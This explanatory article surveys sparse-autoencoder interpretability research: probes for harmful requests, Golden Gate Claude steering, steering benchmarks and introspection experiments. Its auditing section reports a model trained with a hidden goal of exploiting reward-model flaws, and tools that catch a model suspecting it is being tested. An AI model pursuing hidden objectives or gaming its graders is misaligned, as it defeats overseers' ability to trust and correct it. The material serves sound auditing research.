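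In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of SAE features and linear probes on a task that matters for safety, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The team hoped that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

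The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 of a different kind for the final test. It disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, and reserved two jailbreaks for the final test. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a count of the words in that request. The probes read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

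Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE failed to reconstruct some of the information about harmful intent.

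The SAEs did help the researchers spot accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes too. But it thought simpler methods could have found the same problems, and it decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless.

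*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result across a wider range of tasks. Probes built from SAE features did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions, including few examples or wrong labels. This is relevant to the May paper's suggestion that features have an advantage when examples are scarce, although the probing experiments tested classification and the May paper's comparison tested steering.

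Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed the interpretation of the DeepMind result, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts isn't guaranteed to work best. Another reader added that the model may have its own concept that differs slightly from what people mean by harmful intent. A linear probe trained on human labels will find the human version, so a fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should work on tasks people care about if they are to be useful in practice, and that a large gap suggests they failed to find the right concept, whatever the reason. That reply is hard to rebut for someone who wants to monitor a model for harmful requests today. Marks's argument is stronger as a defence of SAEs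 for other purposes, where no labelled examples exist.

Later work raised a more basic doubt about the scores themselves. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fixed parts of an SAE at random values, trained only the rest, and compared it with a fully trained one:

| Test | SAE with frozen random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
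| Classification from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a targeted fact or attribute | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If an SAE can do nearly this well with random parts, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a trained SAE has learned the concepts the model uses. Heap and colleagues had found something similar when they randomized the transformer instead of the SAE.

### Can SAEs help to find a hidden objective?

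SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of the problem. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., March 2025) tested this with a model that had been given a hidden goal. The model tried to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, even where those scores were flawed. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three worked it out.

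The successful teams used SAEs along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more. Nanda, commenting on the forum post by Marks and colleagues, thought such games were among the best ways so far to compare techniques. This game was much closer to what Casper had asked for than anything in the May 2024 paper. The latest post listed in his series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, is titled "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability".

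The case for SAEs weakened when the researchers tried semantic search, a simpler tool that finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. Marks acknowledged that it was a good baseline in the auditing game, and concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. He still saw a role for interpretability where researchers cannot collect data that isolates the problem. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that separate a model that tells people what it thinks is correct from one that tells them what they think is correct. A commenter doubted that this would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

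Anthropic later built a larger test called AuditBench, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated them using 13 different sets of tools. The most effective tools overall were black-box ones, in which a second AI model writes varied prompts and the agent studies the replies without seeing the target's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easier targets. On harder targets, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse. Even when a tool found accurate evidence, the agent sometimes failed to use it, struggled to separate it from noise or drew the wrong conclusion. An auditor therefore needs to recognise which features matter, as well as have a list of relevant ones.

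A newer Anthropic technique, NLA, tries to make this easier by describing a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model doesn't mention this in its reply. AI agents using NLA were also better than baselines at finding the root cause of the misbehaviour in Marks and colleagues' model, without access to the training data. That addresses one weakness of the 2025 audit, but the result comes from a single model, and the AuditBench results show that a tool's usefulness can vary a lot between models.

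## What did Golden Gate Claude show, and what did people make of it?

From 23 May 2024, visitors to Claude's website could click a small bridge logo and talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic took it offline after 24 hours. In Scaling Monosemanticity, Templeton and colleagues had already clamped this feature to ten times its maximum activation, which made the model claim to be the bridge. Anthropic did not state the clamp value for the public version, so the two versions may have behaved differently.

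Anthropic stressed that nobody had asked the model to play a part. Clamping changes the model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. A system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation, would have told Claude to pretend, and fine-tuning would have changed its weights through extra training. Anthropic called clamping "a precise, surgical change". That fairly describes the intervention, which shifts the activations along a single direction, but the effects on conversation were much messier.

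### What the model wrote

When people asked Golden Gate Claude how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, asked Golden Gate Claude for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply had the form of a recipe, with a title, a list of ingredients and seven numbered steps, but most of the content was lost. It left out the pretzels, and the ingredients included a gallon of seawater and a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks". One step called for a hot air balloon or a helicopter, and the cook was to pour the chocolate over the bridge, which would stay open to pedestrians.

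In a longer conversation, posted by riceissa (2024) as *golden gate claude, round 1*, the model opened by welcoming the user to the bridge. When the user asked why it was obsessed, it replied that it had no "particular obsession or fixation on the bridge", and then denied that it kept mentioning it. The user proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten responses. The model agreed, but soon brought up "iconic San Francisco landmarks". In the second round it offered hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco, then at first denied having mentioned the city. In the third it described the bridge rising majestically to the west. It conceded each loss, and eventually gave up and decided to embrace the bridge.

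These transcripts show that the model could understand a rule, agree to it and acknowledge breaking it, and still fail to follow it. They aren't a reliable guide to how often the model went wrong, because people tend to post their funniest conversations.

### Delight, unease and the wish for a slider

Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were delighted. Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* journalist who had covered the paper, joked that "we can stop making LLMs now, this is the best one". On LessWrong, a commenter rewrote the opening of Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" so that the universe was made of bridge spans.

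Others were uncomfortable seeing Claude struggle to avoid the bridge. *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, includes one such conversation. A user asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. The model gave a few steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It broke off with "Whoops, let me start over", and said it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge.

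In a later LessWrong discussion, Fiora Starlight reported feeling "a bit bad for Golden Gate Claude", which had sometimes fought the effect and at other times seemed thrilled by it. Starlight compared steering to a drug, with the strength of the vector as the dose, and thought steering a model without its consent might be ethically fraught. The apparent struggle also has a simpler explanation. The clamp pushed the model toward the bridge while the rest of the network was still processing the user's request, so its answers could swing between the two even if it felt nothing. The transcripts alone therefore can't show whether it felt anything.

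A third group saw a potential product in the demonstration. Jonathan Mannhart found it motivating to talk to a model so excited about its subject, and wanted to be able to choose the subject. Mowshowitz imagined sliders for brevity, humour and expertise, with sycophancy set below zero, and software that would adjust the features to suit each question. Davidad, an AI safety researcher, expected steering to matter as much as system prompts within a few years.

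The user Jskf objected that the current setting "breaks the model too much", because the model misread questions as well as steering its answers toward the bridge. Jskf wished Anthropic had provided a slider for the clamp value. Mannhart agreed that the model was not useful as it stood. A later Anthropic study suggests one reason for the misreading. The company's steering method at that time altered the activations for the whole prompt, including the user's question. If the demonstration worked the same way, the model was processing each question with the bridge feature already amplified.

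### Was any of it new?

Some critics dismissed the research as "just steering vectors with extra steps". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations. Researchers can make one without an SAE, as Templeton and colleagues did in their own small comparison. In 2023, researchers had used steering vectors to stop a maze-solving network from seeking cheese and to steer the language model GPT-2.

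John Pressman thought this objection missed the main benefit of SAEs. People who build a steering vector choose the concept themselves, which works for controlling a model but reveals little about "what the model natively thinks". An SAE finds features without anyone choosing them first, so its results are evidence that the model has learned humanlike concepts. Neel Nanda thought the two sides were arguing about different things. In Nanda's view, the paper was meant to show that SAEs scale and find meaningful abstract features, while the critics were responding to hype, much of it from people who had never heard of steering and were amazed that anyone could make a model keep talking about a bridge. Nanda credited Anthropic with steering the largest model he could recall anyone steering, and with using imaginative features such as bad code, but considered this "a difference in degree not kind".

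Nanda was right about the demonstration. Visitors could not have told whether the bridge direction came from an SAE or from a handful of texts about bridges. Pressman's argument depends on the catalogue of features, which visitors did not see. It also needs qualifying because SAEs that differ only in their random seed can find quite different features, so some of what an SAE finds reflects the SAE's training as well as what the model "natively thinks".

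### What a successful clamp proves

If clamping a feature makes a model talk about bridges, the feature's direction can cause bridge talk, which a list of texts that activate the feature can't show. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that a unit can seem to mean different things in different datasets, and that a successful steering experiment helps rule out this kind of illusion.

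But clamping bypasses the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. Suppose two bridge features have the same decoder direction, but one is active only on text about the bridge and the other mostly on irrelevant text. Clamping either one far above its normal range has nearly the same effect on the model, because the activity that the clamp replaces is small by comparison. The demonstration therefore provides almost no evidence about the feature's specificity or sensitivity, and doesn't address the complaint that most of its activations were weak and off-topic. It also doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strengths, which are far below the value used in the paper.

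### How well does steering work?

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested steering on questions with measurable answers. It selected 29 features related to social bias and politics and added each one to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

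Within the usable range, turning up many features had the expected effect. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while one for left-wing politics reduced it by 47%. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

Turning up a feature also had side effects that its label did not predict. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10%, but age bias by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active don't reliably predict the effect of turning it up.

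Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, give an example of too much steering. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered several endings, some using "he" and others "she". With the gender bias feature set to 5, it chose "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. With the feature set to 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

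The appendix also shows that ordinary prompts have side effects. Claude chose anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51% of the time, depending on which view of abortion the team told it to hold. Some of the spillover from steering may therefore reflect political opinions that tend to appear together in Claude's training text, rather than a defect of steering itself.

The first large comparison of methods came in January 2025, when Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered everyday instructions. Another language model then gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

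score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Willison's recipe would probably get full marks for the concept and a low score for following the instruction.

| Method | What it needs for each concept | Average score | Share of comparisons won against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 | 94.5% |
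| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 72 example answers | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| Difference in means | 72 examples with the concept and 72 without | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | A trained SAE and a labelled feature | 0.165 | – |

In the May paper, the simpler difference-in-means method mostly did worse than SAE features when it had only one or two examples of each kind. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, with 72 of each, it did better than the SAE on average. The benchmark favored SAEs in one respect, because it took its concepts from a list of SAE features, so there was always a feature to try. But Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels on that list were often shallow, which explained at least part of the SAE's poor result.

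Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much the labels mattered. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. With features from several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and several times better than the original SAE result. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions, but they also describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

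A separate experiment aimed to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and an Eiffel Tower feature. The feature came from the middle of the network and had a maximum observed activation of 4.77. The right steering strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but steering had no obvious effect on its answer to a request for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas featured the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was repetitive gibberish. Strengths above 20, about four times the maximum activation, almost always produced gibberish, although Anthropic had gone up to ten times the maximum with Claude.

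On 400 instructions, the steered Llama scored 0.44 on AxBench's scale, and the same model with a prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67. Clamping the feature worked somewhat better than adding its direction, and discouraging repetition also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once worked only slightly better than steering one.

These results are compatible with the demonstration's success. Anthropic used a larger model and picked a feature that worked well. Its visitors had come to see the bridge, so they didn't mind a useless recipe. AxBench, by contrast, measured typical features and penalised bad answers. As for Davidad's forecast, none of these comparisons found that SAE steering works better than a prompt.

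### Can a model notice that someone is steering it?

According to Transformer, the apple pie conversation led Jack Lindsey of Anthropic to wonder whether a model that recognises it has done something odd could also detect the internal cause. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting experiments.

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when it was asked to talk about the word and subtracting its average activations for other words. These were simple steering vectors, not SAE features. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never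 claimed to detect one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own words, as a model with an obsession might do after a few sentences. By that standard, Golden Gate Claude's "Whoops" is not evidence of introspection, because it came after the bridge had appeared in the recipe. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model say yes, and found that they did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions. When Lindsey gave the model no explanation of the set-up and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the injection.

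Two studies from 2026 examined what the models were detecting. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. This suggests the model can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at many layers Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. At one of the layers where it passed this check, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald found that genuine detection exceeded these false claims at the better layers,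 but the margin is smaller than a false positive rate of zero would suggest.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on the answer pairs. Assistant training also seems to hold the ability back. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. This might also explain why Golden Gate Claude denied its obsession so flatly, though nobody has tested the idea on Claude 3 Sonnet.

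Lindsey also told Claude to think about a word, or not to think about it, while copying an unrelated sentence. The word appeared more strongly in the model's activations when Claude was told to think about it, but it stayed slightly above the normal level even when Claude was told not to. In July 2026, Anthropic described a similar test with the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*. While Claude copied the sentence, the concepts "bridge" and "California" were active in what the company calls J-space, a small internal workspace the model uses for ideas it does not put into words.
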